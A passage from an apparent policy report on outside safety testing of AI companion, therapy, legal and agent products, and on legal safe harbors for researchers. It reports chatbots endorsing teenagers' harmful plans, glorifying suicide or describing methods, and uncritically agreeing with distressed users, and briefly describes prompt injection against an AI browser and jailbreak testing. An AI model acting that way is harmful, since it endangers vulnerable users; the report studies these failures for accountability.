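The tests of companion and therapy apps resemble the example study more closely. Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, played three troubled teenagers in conversations with ten chatbots. Each teenager asked every bot to endorse two bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or dating a 24-year-old teacher. The paper reports 19 endorsements out of 60 opportunities, although both of its tables add up to 20.

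The bots handled obvious danger well. None supported trying cocaine, and only one supported taking a knife to school. But nine of the ten endorsed a depressed girl's plan to spend a month in her room talking only to her AI friends. Three supported her wish to join those friends "in eternity", perhaps without recognizing it as a euphemism for suicide. An app that passes a test of explicit statements could still respond badly to a teenager who talks like this.

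Clark also tested ChatGPT and Life Coach Robin, a custom version of ChatGPT that is close to a wrapper product. Each endorsed one idea out of six. Six questions are too few to show that the two behave alike, because one endorsement in six is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. Clark also tested two therapist characters on Character.AI, a site where users create their own chatbots. One endorsed one idea and the other endorsed three, so a result for one character may not hold for another on the same site.

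A larger study, *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025), tested 25 heavily visited chatbots, 15 of them companions and 10 general assistants. One investigator played a teenager in three situations: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two pediatricians then graded the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

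| | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Response was appropriate | 22% | 83% |
| Recognized that the teenager needed professional care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific source of help | 11% | 73% |

The difference between the groups is far too large to be due to chance. But the study can't rank individual apps, because each was tested in only one conversation per situation.

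Apps sold for mental health don't necessarily do better. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a research review, describes a test in which Pichowicz and colleagues sent simulated crisis messages to 29 commercial chatbot apps. According to the review, none of the apps responded adequately, 14 failed even a relaxed standard, and they often couldn't supply an emergency contact.

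Other results look better. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, another review, reports that most chatbots offered crisis resources in tests that imitated how teenagers talk, including tests by Common Sense Media, and that chatbots had improved at answering direct statements such as "I want to end it". But the same review cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the nonprofit that X sued, in which a chatbot gave harmful answers to a fictional 13-year-old 44% of the time. These findings can all be true, because a chatbot may offer a helpline when a user is in obvious distress and still answer a harmful question a few messages later.

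### The largest test of companion apps

For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) held 960 conversations with the public versions of six products. No vendor took part. Most of the team works at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

A language model played six people, among them a teenage girl, a middle-aged man and an elderly widow, in conversations of 20 turns each. The person was thinking about suicide in half the conversations and planning it in the other half. A second model, GPT-5.4, then marked every reply for nine kinds of harmful behavior, such as agreeing with a hopeless belief or drawing the user away from other people. Each row of the table gives the share of 120 conversations that received at least five such marks.

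| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful marks |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best-friend character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The therapist character did worst. The companion apps also became more harmful as the danger grew. Replika's average rose from 6 harmful marks per conversation when the user was thinking about suicide to 18 when the user was planning it, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. In 170 of the 240 planning conversations with companion apps, the app glorified suicide, moved the user closer to acting, or described a method.

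At the earlier stage, the companion apps responded sympathetically fairly often, but they referred users to crisis help 5.4% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots.

The exact percentages warrant caution. Six experts approved the definitions of the harmful behaviors, but their approval doesn't show that GPT-5.4's marks match a human reading of the transcripts. One reply could also receive several marks, so the number of marks can exceed the number of bad replies. GPT-5.4 may have favored GPT-5.5, a newer model from the same company, but favoritism can't explain the whole ranking, because Claude ranked above GPT-5.5.

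Grok's results also complicate the conclusion that companion apps are the problem, because Grok is a general chatbot that did about as badly as the companions. It accounts for around 60% of the harmful marks in the general group. Liao and colleagues say their data can't separate the effects of system prompts, training and product design. They compared companion apps with other companies' chatbots, not with the models the apps run on. Companion companies may also train or adapt their own models, so some of these apps may not strictly be wrapper products.

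*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika with nine invented users in 25 scenarios, then repeated the test on Character.AI. On Character.AI, 35.7% of 1,586 exchanges contained a harmful response. The rate rose to 60.3% when the user announced a risky intention and the app supported and mirrored it. Juneja and Lomidze conclude that the harm often comes from agreeing with the user without reservation, and less from hostility. This may be hard to fix because companion apps are designed to be agreeable.

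### Did the terms allow these tests?

Age rules were the most obvious obstacle. Nine of the 15 companion chatbots in the study by Brewster and colleagues set a minimum age of 18, and the investigator played a teenager on all of them. Clark found that a tester can do this without registering falsely. Four of the ten bots Clark tested asked account holders to confirm they were at least 18, which an adult can do truthfully. The bots carried on as before when the user claimed in conversation to be much younger.

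The researcher in the example study could avoid giving a false age at sign-up by using the same approach. The terms might still forbid misleading the service in other ways. The approach also can't show how an app treats an account identified as a teenager's, since the test account is an adult's.

In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 30 questions about suicide. They sent each model every question 100 times through its consumer app and 100 times through an API, for a total of 30,000 responses. They used a script to operate the consumer websites and state that this complied with the platforms' terms.

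This seems to conflict with OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms, which restrict scripts, unless the team had permission when it ran its tests in March 2026. The team also kept each run in a separate browser session, partly to make the platforms less likely to notice one user repeatedly asking about suicide. Separating the sessions was good experimental practice because it kept the runs independent, but a company could call it avoiding detection. An ethics board had exempted the study because it involved no human subjects, but that doesn't settle whether the study complied with the companies' terms.

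On the six most dangerous questions, the models gave a direct answer 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% of the time in the apps. ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern, with 35 direct answers out of 600 in the app and one through the API. One possible reason is Azure's default content filter, since the team accessed OpenAI's model through that cloud service. Azure can't be the whole explanation, because the team also accessed Grok through it, and Grok answered these questions far more often.

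Cantor and colleagues expect apps built on these APIs to fall between the two rates, depending on what the developer adds. That is plausible, but they didn't test any such apps.

| Test | Products and sample | How the testers got in | Relation to the terms | Was the underlying model tested too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | 3 legal tools, 202 questions each | Existing access to two; Thomson Reuters opened the third after publication | Obeyed LexisNexis' ban on scripts | Partly: GPT-4, without documents |
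| Clark | 10 therapy and companion bots, 6 proposals each | Ordinary use | Adult playing a minor on four bots for adults only | For one custom version of ChatGPT |
| Brewster and colleagues | 25 chatbots, 3 conversations each | Ordinary use | Adult playing a minor; nine companions were for adults only | No |
| Liao and colleagues | 6 products, 960 conversations | Public interfaces | No vendor took part | No |
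| Cantor and colleagues | 5 providers' chatbots, 30,000 responses | Script on consumer websites, plus APIs | Team says it complied | Yes, but no wrapper products |

Neither Clark nor Brewster and colleagues report how the companies reacted to their tests. The strongest response to any outside test of a wrapper product came from OpenAI, which suspended the maker of the Kumma bear after the consumer group PIRG tested the toy. None of the academic papers is known to have had a similar effect, perhaps because a talking bear attracts more news coverage than academic results.

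### Tests that companies agree to

Testing with companies' consent solves the problem of access but lets them choose whether to take part. Vals AI, a benchmarking company, asks legal AI vendors to opt in. Its first report, in February 2025, compared four tools with human lawyers on seven tasks. Vals AI's *Industry Reports* notes that Lexis+ AI "was initially evaluated but withdrew" from the sections the report covered.

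The second report, in October 2025, covered legal research, which was also the subject of the Stanford study. It tested ChatGPT and three specialized tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 questions. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that all the market leaders were missing. According to Legaltech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't opt in and gave no reason. A third large company, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before the final results came out, saying that the benchmark wasn't designed for enterprise tools.

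That may well have been the reason. But if companies can leave before publication, readers can't know whether the missing scores were bad. The headline finding, that AI now beats lawyers at legal research, applies to the products that stayed, and the most widely used tools could be better or worse.

Thomson Reuters has since built its own test, in which lawyers reviewed CoCounsel Legal's work on 50 complex tasks. Alexander (2026), the company's vice president responsible for CoCounsel's reliability, describes it in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*. The tasks may be more realistic than the Stanford questions, but the company chose them, ran the test and decided what to publish.

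Testers can run much larger tests when the developer cooperates. When GovTech tested its two chatbots, it disguised 1,600 plain prompts with attack techniques to reach a total of 35,200. That is about 170 times as many as the Stanford team could paste in by hand. Goh and colleagues recommend that developers give testers a single API for the whole application, including its filters and system prompt, which would let a script test the same product that users get.

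GovTech tested the chatbots before their release, and the developers fixed problems that the tests found, which is more than most outside tests achieve. However, GovTech was testing its own products, and the paper gives no safety scores, so the public can't tell how safe the chatbots were before or after the fixes. Singapore has tried to spread the practice beyond government, though its efforts depend on developers who want to be tested. Its Global AI Assurance Pilot paired companies that had deployed AI applications with specialist testers, and a starter kit explains how to test applications built on language models.

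### What the makers of AI agents disclose

AI agents are applications that carry out tasks with tools, such as filling in forms on a website. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so many are wrapper products.

The index documents third-party testing for three of the 30 agents: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. All three belong to model providers, so none is a wrapper product. For 23 agents, the team found no information about third-party testing. Companies disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 agents. They were more willing to publish capability test scores, which were available for nine.

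HubSpot disclosed that an outside firm had tried to break into its Breeze product, which runs only on OpenAI's models, but it did not publish the firm's methods or results.

Missing information doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. But the team gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four offered substantive comments. A company with a good independent result would have had a strong reason to send it in.

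The index also counts what companies disclose, so it can miss testing done by outsiders. It lists no third-party testing for Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, although security researchers had found several flaws in it during 2025. In one kind of attack, text on a malicious web page could act as a command to the assistant. Another used a web address to extract data from services the user had connected.

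Security researchers seem to get access to these products more easily than safety testers do, as is the case with AI vendors generally. Of the 30 agents, 18 have a bug bounty or a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and eight have known security incidents or reported concerns.

Staufer and colleagues chose prominent, general-purpose agents and left out specialized ones, such as those for legal work. Most of the agents they chose come from large or well-funded companies. A small developer with no safety staff probably discloses less.

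### Regulators who can demand answers

A government agency can sometimes get information that is unavailable to outside testers. In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into how companion chatbots affect children. It sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Snap and the developer of Character.AI, under a law that lets it demand information without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The agency asked how the companies test for harm before and after release.

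Snap's inclusion in the FTC's inquiry matters because My AI launched as a wrapper product. Snap can explain which protections it added and which it left to its provider. It may also know how many teenagers have talked to My AI about self-harm. But the FTC doesn't have to publish what it learns, and a company's account of its own tests is not independent evidence.

The two approaches work best together. IMDA's researchers tested companion apps as ordinary users would and produced numbers that anyone can examine, but they couldn't explain the failures. An agency with the power to demand a system prompt could start from such a result and find out what caused it.

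### How far do the results extend to other applications?

Lexis+ AI described an overruled case as good law, and that single error was enough to disprove any claim that its answers were free of mistakes. Estimating how common failures are across all applications is much harder, because testers didn't choose the products at random.

Testers pick popular text chatbots that anyone can sign up for. They also pick products that raise concerns people already have, since several families have blamed chatbots for a suicide and judges have sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases. Tools sold only to businesses are much harder to get into, as the Stanford team found, and so are small apps that no researcher has heard of. Terms of service also affect which products get tested, because they make some riskier to test than others.

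A hypothetical example shows how much this selection could matter. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 apps on the market handle a crisis badly, and complaints draw testers to them, making each bad app four times as likely to be tested as a good one. About 31% of the tested apps will then be bad, compared with 10% of all apps. If researchers are also twice as likely to publish when they find a failure, bad apps will make up 47% of the published results.

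These studies can also make the market look safer than it is. Well-known companies have more money for safety and more to lose from a scandal, so obscure apps may be worse than any in the studies. Opt-in benchmarks probably also make the market look better than it is. Nobody knows whether this bias is larger than the opposite one.

The same argument has already taken place over self-driving cars. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody can rank car companies by counting reported crashes. A company whose cars drive more miles, or in harder conditions, will have more crashes even if its software is just as good. Researchers could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers only because they knew the cars had driven 7.14 million miles without a human driver, and they still had to match the roads and conditions.

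Calculating a companion app's failure rate requires the number of conversations it has had with users in distress, which only the developer knows. Suppose journalists report ten harmful conversations on one app and two on another. If the first app had a million conversations with users in distress and the second had 10,000, the second is failing 20 times as often. A controlled test avoids this problem by giving every app the same conversations, as IMDA's researchers did. The resulting failure rate still applies only to the kinds of user the testers invented, who in that study used Singaporean turns of phrase.

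Most of these results also come from a single round of testing. The Stanford team did more testing later to add a missing product, not to see whether Lexis+ AI had improved. Liao and colleagues describe their findings as a snapshot from May to July 2026 and warn that developers change companion apps without announcing new versions.

Replika comes closest to having a record over time, since three of these studies tested it. In 2025 it endorsed three of Clark's six proposals. Juneja and Lomidze then tested it with their nine invented users, and in 2026, 77% of IMDA's conversations with it received five or more harmful marks. But each team asked different questions and defined harm in its own way, so finding out whether Replika became safer or more dangerous would require running the same test on it at two different times.

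## What changes would open applications to testing?

Most proposals for protecting outside testers apply to the companies that make AI models and would leave a wrapper developer's own terms in force. A few could cover wrapper products directly. HackerOne has asked the government for a broader charging policy, which would apply to any tested application. Researchers have asked Congress to protect people who test AI systems, but no bill introduced in 2025 or 2026 appears to do so. Model providers could also require their customers to permit testing, though nobody seems to have proposed this.

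### Promises not to sue or ban

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues published sample wording for a legal and a technical safe harbor, which they wanted major AI developers to adopt. The legal safe harbor resembles the one HackerOne later published.

The technical promise adds protections that HackerOne's text lacks. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, and would reinstate any it had wrongly suspended. It couldn't use possible harm to its interests as a reason to restrict research, and it would no longer be the sole judge of who had acted in good faith. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days.

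Over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting safe harbors for AI researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that several companies had indicated they wouldn't change their policies until the government compelled them to. Stanford HAI argued in a 2025 brief that policymakers should mandate safe harbors if companies don't adopt them.

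A company can permit testing in simple terms. In 2024, Cohere's usage policy stated that "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks are allowable", as long as testers reported the forbidden output. But Cohere did not explicitly promise not to sue, and its terms also forbid benchmarking, so a tester would still want legal advice.

For a wrapper product, the developer and the model provider would both have to make these promises, because neither can waive the other's terms.

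### What if an abuser claims to be a researcher?

Companies have a serious objection to promising not to ban researchers. Someone who wants instructions for building a weapon can claim to be testing whether the model will give them. A company that has made this promise must then investigate the claim, and the account may stay open while it does.

The objection is weak against the legal promise, because AI companies hardly ever sue their users and Longpre and colleagues would protect only people who could later show that they had followed the law and the disclosure rules. It is much stronger against the technical promise, because someone whose account stays open can keep using it to get harmful answers.

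Klyman and colleagues reply that safety testing adds no risk, since foreign adversaries would find the same flaws without it. That goes too far, because even if a government may be able to find a jailbreak by itself, a less skilled abuser may learn of it only from a researcher's paper. The 2024 safe harbor paper is more cautious, accepting that others may weigh the risks differently and calling for more empirical work on the trade-off.

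The danger also depends on the product. An abuser who fools a companion app's developer gets a companion that will discuss self-harm, which is a risk mainly to people already vulnerable. But if the app runs on Claude, unlimited permission to jailbreak the app is also permission to ask Claude about biological weapons. A safe harbor for an application could reduce this risk by covering only tests for harms that its ordinary users might encounter.

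#### Telling researchers from abusers

Longpre and colleagues suggest several ways to tell the two apart. For example, a company could let universities and nonprofits decide who gets access. Each institution would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers using Meta's data.

Researchers could instead register in advance, giving their names, affiliation, API key, timeline and the forbidden topics they plan to test. The company would consult the form only if it flagged the account, and would then check that the institution was recognized, that the prompts matched the plan, and that the researcher had followed the disclosure rules. A researcher whose account was suspended anyway could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision in perhaps 30 days.

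| Method | Main cost | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting by universities or nonprofits | The institution reviews projects and answers for misuse | Independent researchers, and institutions the company won't accept |
| Registration in advance | A form for the researcher, and a check by the company when it flags an account | People without a recognized institution, and anyone who finds a flaw by chance |
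| Appeal after a suspension | Reviewers' time, and weeks of delay for the researcher | People who can't wait, such as students near a deadline |
| Proof of good faith in court | Legal fees | People who can't afford a lawyer |

Restricting who may claim protection as a researcher reduces the number of claims to check but excludes some researchers. Suppose a provider flags 10,000 accounts for jailbreaking, 100 belonging to researchers and the rest to abusers. If anyone may claim protection, and all the researchers and one in ten abusers do, the provider gets 100 true claims and 990 false ones. At 15 minutes each, checking them takes about 270 hours. If only people registered through a university may claim it, perhaps 60 researchers and ten abusers will qualify. Checking their claims takes less than 18 hours, but the other 40 researchers have no protection.

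Independent researchers already have the most trouble getting companies' permission, so strict vetting would exclude many of the people who most need a safe harbor. Strict vetting makes sense for tests involving biological weapons, where one mistake could be disastrous. For testing a companion app, registration and a quick appeal seem sufficient.

Brundage and colleagues also favor review after the fact. They would protect researchers from lawsuits and suspensions, but only if the researchers could show in a dispute that they had met conditions set in advance. They add that companies could promise this protection by contract without waiting for a law.

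#### Why registration is harder for wrapper products

The registration form has a field for an API key, but someone testing a companion app doesn't have one. The provider sees only the developer's key, so the developer would have to tell the provider which users were registered testers. This is technically possible, since OpenAI's API lets developers attach an identifier for each end user, but it requires the developer's cooperation.

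Registration can also spoil the test, because a developer who knows which 20 accounts belong to the researcher can give them a more cautious version of the app. To prevent this, the researcher could deposit the list of accounts with a university, which would disclose an account only after the company had flagged it. The company would get proof of advance registration without learning beforehand which accounts to treat differently.

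### Sending a flaw report to every company it affects

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposes a system for reporting flaws. Testers would describe flaws on a standard form, so that companies could reproduce and sort them more easily. Companies would run disclosure programs that cover more than security flaws and protect the people who report problems. A shared system would send each report to every company the flaw might affect, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

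This proposal suits wrapper products better than most do. Suppose the example study finds that the companion app describes methods of self-harm after a long conversation. The developer can rewrite its system prompt, but the provider may need to fix the model, and other apps on the same model may have the same problem. At present, the researcher would have to identify these companies and contact each one.

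However, a system that shares unfixed jailbreaks with hundreds of small companies could leak. Its operators could limit that risk by sending the full prompts only to companies able to fix the flaw, and a general warning to the rest. Companies might also get too many poor reports. A standard form would help to sort them, but someone would still have to read them.

Better reporting also doesn't give anyone permission to test. A researcher whose accounts the app closes after five conversations may have nothing to report.

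### Standard terms for research and benchmarking

Companies could also allow testing in their terms of service. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum, modeled on the academic licenses that universities sign for software and datasets. It would explicitly permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, with "appropriate ethical oversight". They want policymakers and research institutions to press companies to adopt it.

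A standard text would save each company from writing its own, and a wrapper developer could adopt it as easily as OpenAI could. But the requirement for ethical oversight could cause trouble. University ethics boards mainly protect human subjects, and the example study has none, because a script plays the teenager. The board might exempt the study without considering whether it was ethical to jailbreak the app, and a company could then argue that nobody had overseen the work. A researcher outside a university may not have a board to ask. The addendum would need to define what kind of review counts, which the one-paragraph proposal doesn't do.

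Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect good-faith benchmarking for academic research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial motive and notify the provider within a fixed period. This protection would override clauses like Cohere's, but excluding testers with commercial motives could rule out companies such as Vals AI, which produced some of the few published comparisons of legal tools. Notifying the provider before a test would also give it time to prepare, so it would be better to notify it afterwards.

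Abraham and Bucknall's proposal concerns model providers, but they pair it with a disclosure rule that would be particularly useful for applications. Providers would have to log changes to system prompts, filters, retrieval and other components within a set time. If wrapper developers had to do the same, a researcher who saw the companion app's failure rate drop from 5% to 1% could check whether the system prompt had changed that month. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist because of the cost and the exposure to audits. The cost would be harder on a small developer, though a dated list of changes isn't expensive to keep.

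### A wider charging policy

The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research covers security flaws. In October 2025, HackerOne (2025) asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to lead an effort to protect AI testing for other harms, such as toxic content and unintended outcomes. HackerOne had asked the Justice Department in April 2024 to amend the policy, and said in the 2025 letter that the government had not yet extended the protection.

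The department could make this change without Congress. The change would automatically cover wrapper products, because the policy applies to the tester's conduct regardless of who owns the model. It would most help a researcher who continued the example study after a cease-and-desist letter, since the exception for security research may not cover them now.

An abuser could again claim to be a researcher, but a prosecutor can investigate that claim before deciding whether to bring charges. A more important weakness is that the policy would restrain only federal prosecutors, not companies. Prosecution is already the least likely consequence for most testers, so a wider policy would mainly reassure cautious researchers and the lawyers who advise them.

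### What the law already requires

Recent AI laws mostly regulate companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers of these models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These requirements don't apply to a company that only rents a model through an API. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the California law has no mechanism to verify that even large developers keep their commitments.

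Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028, but only of large frontier developers and only for catastrophic risks. Under the White House's voluntary accord, six large companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire outside auditors.

Kalkar and colleagues list several other state laws on independent verification organizations, expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set standards. California's SB 813, which passed in September 2026, lets these organizations seek official recognition but doesn't require companies to use them. Its companion, AB 1405, creates a state registry that AI auditors must join by 2029.

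Connecticut's HB 5222 comes closer to covering wrapper products because it created a pilot in which up to five approved bodies assess AI systems, not just models. Companies that pass can get some evidentiary support in civil cases, which the developer of a companion app might find valuable if a family sued. But participation is voluntary, so a developer who expects to do badly can stay out.

State laws on companion chatbots bind wrapper developers. California's SB 243 requires operators to publish their procedures for preventing content about suicide and, starting in July 2027, to report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. New York also requires companion apps to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Neither law gives outsiders a right to test the apps, but researchers could compare an app's behavior with the procedures published under California's law.

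| Law or agreement | Whom it covers | Main duty | Does it reach wrapper developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety frameworks and incident reports | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly outside audits from 2028 | No |
| White House accord | Six large companies, voluntarily | Outside auditors | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Companies that volunteer | Assessment by an approved body | Yes, if they volunteer |
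| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Published procedures and yearly reports | Yes, but without outside testing |
| EU code of practice | Providers of the most powerful models that sign it | Access for outside evaluators | No |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models contains something close to both safe harbors. Providers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. Evaluators must meet conditions such as following the company's disclosure procedure and not misusing users' data. The promise applies to models that pose systemic risks, so developers of companion apps don't make this promise.

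The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on applications for high-risk uses such as hiring and education, but it lets most of their makers assess their own compliance. A companion app would normally fall outside those uses. The act also requires model providers to give information to the companies that build on their models. That could help wrapper developers run better tests, but the requirement doesn't extend to outside researchers.

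### Bills in Congress

Congress is considering several proposals for checking AI systems, but they too concentrate on frontier developers. LawAI's commentary on the draft Great American AI Act describes a system in which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee independent verification organizations. Kalkar and colleagues note that the draft would protect these organizations from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. This legal safe harbor would cover only licensed testers who assess frontier models. The draft would also restrict state AI laws for three years, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It is unclear whether this restriction would affect a state law protecting researchers.

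The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced on July 23, 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, adds that it would create a public registry of large developers and have a government watchdog check each year whether auditors remain independent of those developers. In November 2026, three House members released an outline of a third proposal, the SAFE AI Act. The announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency at frontier labs, but doesn't mention protection for outside researchers.

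The RISE Act of 2025 would offer a "safe harbor" to developers rather than testers. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, developers would be protected from some lawsuits if they published documentation, including the full system prompt with any redactions justified. A published system prompt would help testers explain an app's failures. But the protection would cover only tools for professionals such as doctors and lawyers, so the Act would give a companion app's developer no reason to publish one.

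#### A law for researchers

In June 2024, Klyman and colleagues suggested that Congress extend a proposed safe harbor for social media research to generative AI platforms. The safe harbor was part of the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Unlike a company's promise, a law would protect researchers from companies that didn't want to be tested, and it could bind both the wrapper developer and the model provider.

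Whether a law protecting testers would cover applications depends on its definitions. The platforms named, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI's API, supply models to wrapper products. A law limited to these platforms would protect someone who tested GPT through the API but might not protect someone who tested a companion app built on it. To protect both, the law would have to cover products offered to the public, whoever made the model.

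Brundage and colleagues warn that a carelessly written safe harbor could leave nobody liable for harm. In the example study, the provider might suspend the app for a week because of the researcher's prompts. If the law barred the developer from suing the researcher but allowed the suspension, the developer would bear a loss it hadn't caused. A law could avoid this by also forbidding providers to punish developers for protected tests. Researchers who stole data or ignored the disclosure rules would remain liable.

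Kalkar and colleagues want verification bodies to examine applications as well as models, choosing what to examine based on the risk of each use. The same model might need an independent check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. Model providers would have to share information with the evaluators, and an evaluator who didn't get enough information could publish a finding of insufficient evidence. This would produce much better explanations than outside testing can, but it would cost more and would help approved evaluators rather than outside researchers without approval.

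### Could model providers require developers to allow testing?

Model providers already use their contracts to control what happens in other companies' apps. A provider could also use its contract to open those apps to outside testing, by requiring each developer to promise its users that it won't sue or ban people who test the app in good faith.

The promise would have to appear in the app's own terms, because a researcher isn't a party to the contract between the provider and the developer and might not be able to enforce a promise made only there. The provider would also need to waive its own ban on jailbreaking for the same tests. Together, the two waivers would give researchers the permission they need from both companies.

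Developers would have good reason to object, since they would pay for the tests and suffer the bad publicity. Some might move to a provider without the clause or run a downloadable model themselves. A provider could make the clause more acceptable by promising not to suspend an app over registered tests and not to charge the developer for any resulting claims. The provider would benefit too, since it would rather learn about a problem, such as a teddy bear that discusses knives, from a researcher than from a newspaper. But it might be reluctant to enforce the clause against paying customers.

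No provider seems to have tried this. The nearest proposal concerns a large buyer, the Defense Department. Klyman and colleagues drafted a provision that would expand the department's bug bounty for AI models to include "unsafe model behaviors", and would have the department ensure, where appropriate, that its contracts allowed for participation. A hospital or school district could demand a similar right when buying a wrapper product, but this wouldn't help with apps that people download for themselves.

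### Could app stores do it?

Apple and Google could require the same promise from every AI app in their stores. Developers couldn't avoid this requirement by switching model providers. Google Play already requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output. From 2017 to 2024, Google also paid researchers who found security flaws in other companies' popular Android apps, so it has experience encouraging outside security testing of products it didn't make. Neither store appears to require developers to permit safety testing, and nobody seems to have proposed such a rule.

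An app store would have to settle disputes over whether a banned user was a researcher, and removing an app is a severe penalty for one wrongly closed account. The store could start by requiring AI apps to publish a testing policy and a contact address, which would be easier to check. The rule would not cover products sold outside app stores, including most legal research tools and the software inside toys.

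A store also can't waive the model provider's rules, so the researcher in the example study would still need the provider's permission to jailbreak the companion or ask it for methods of self-harm.
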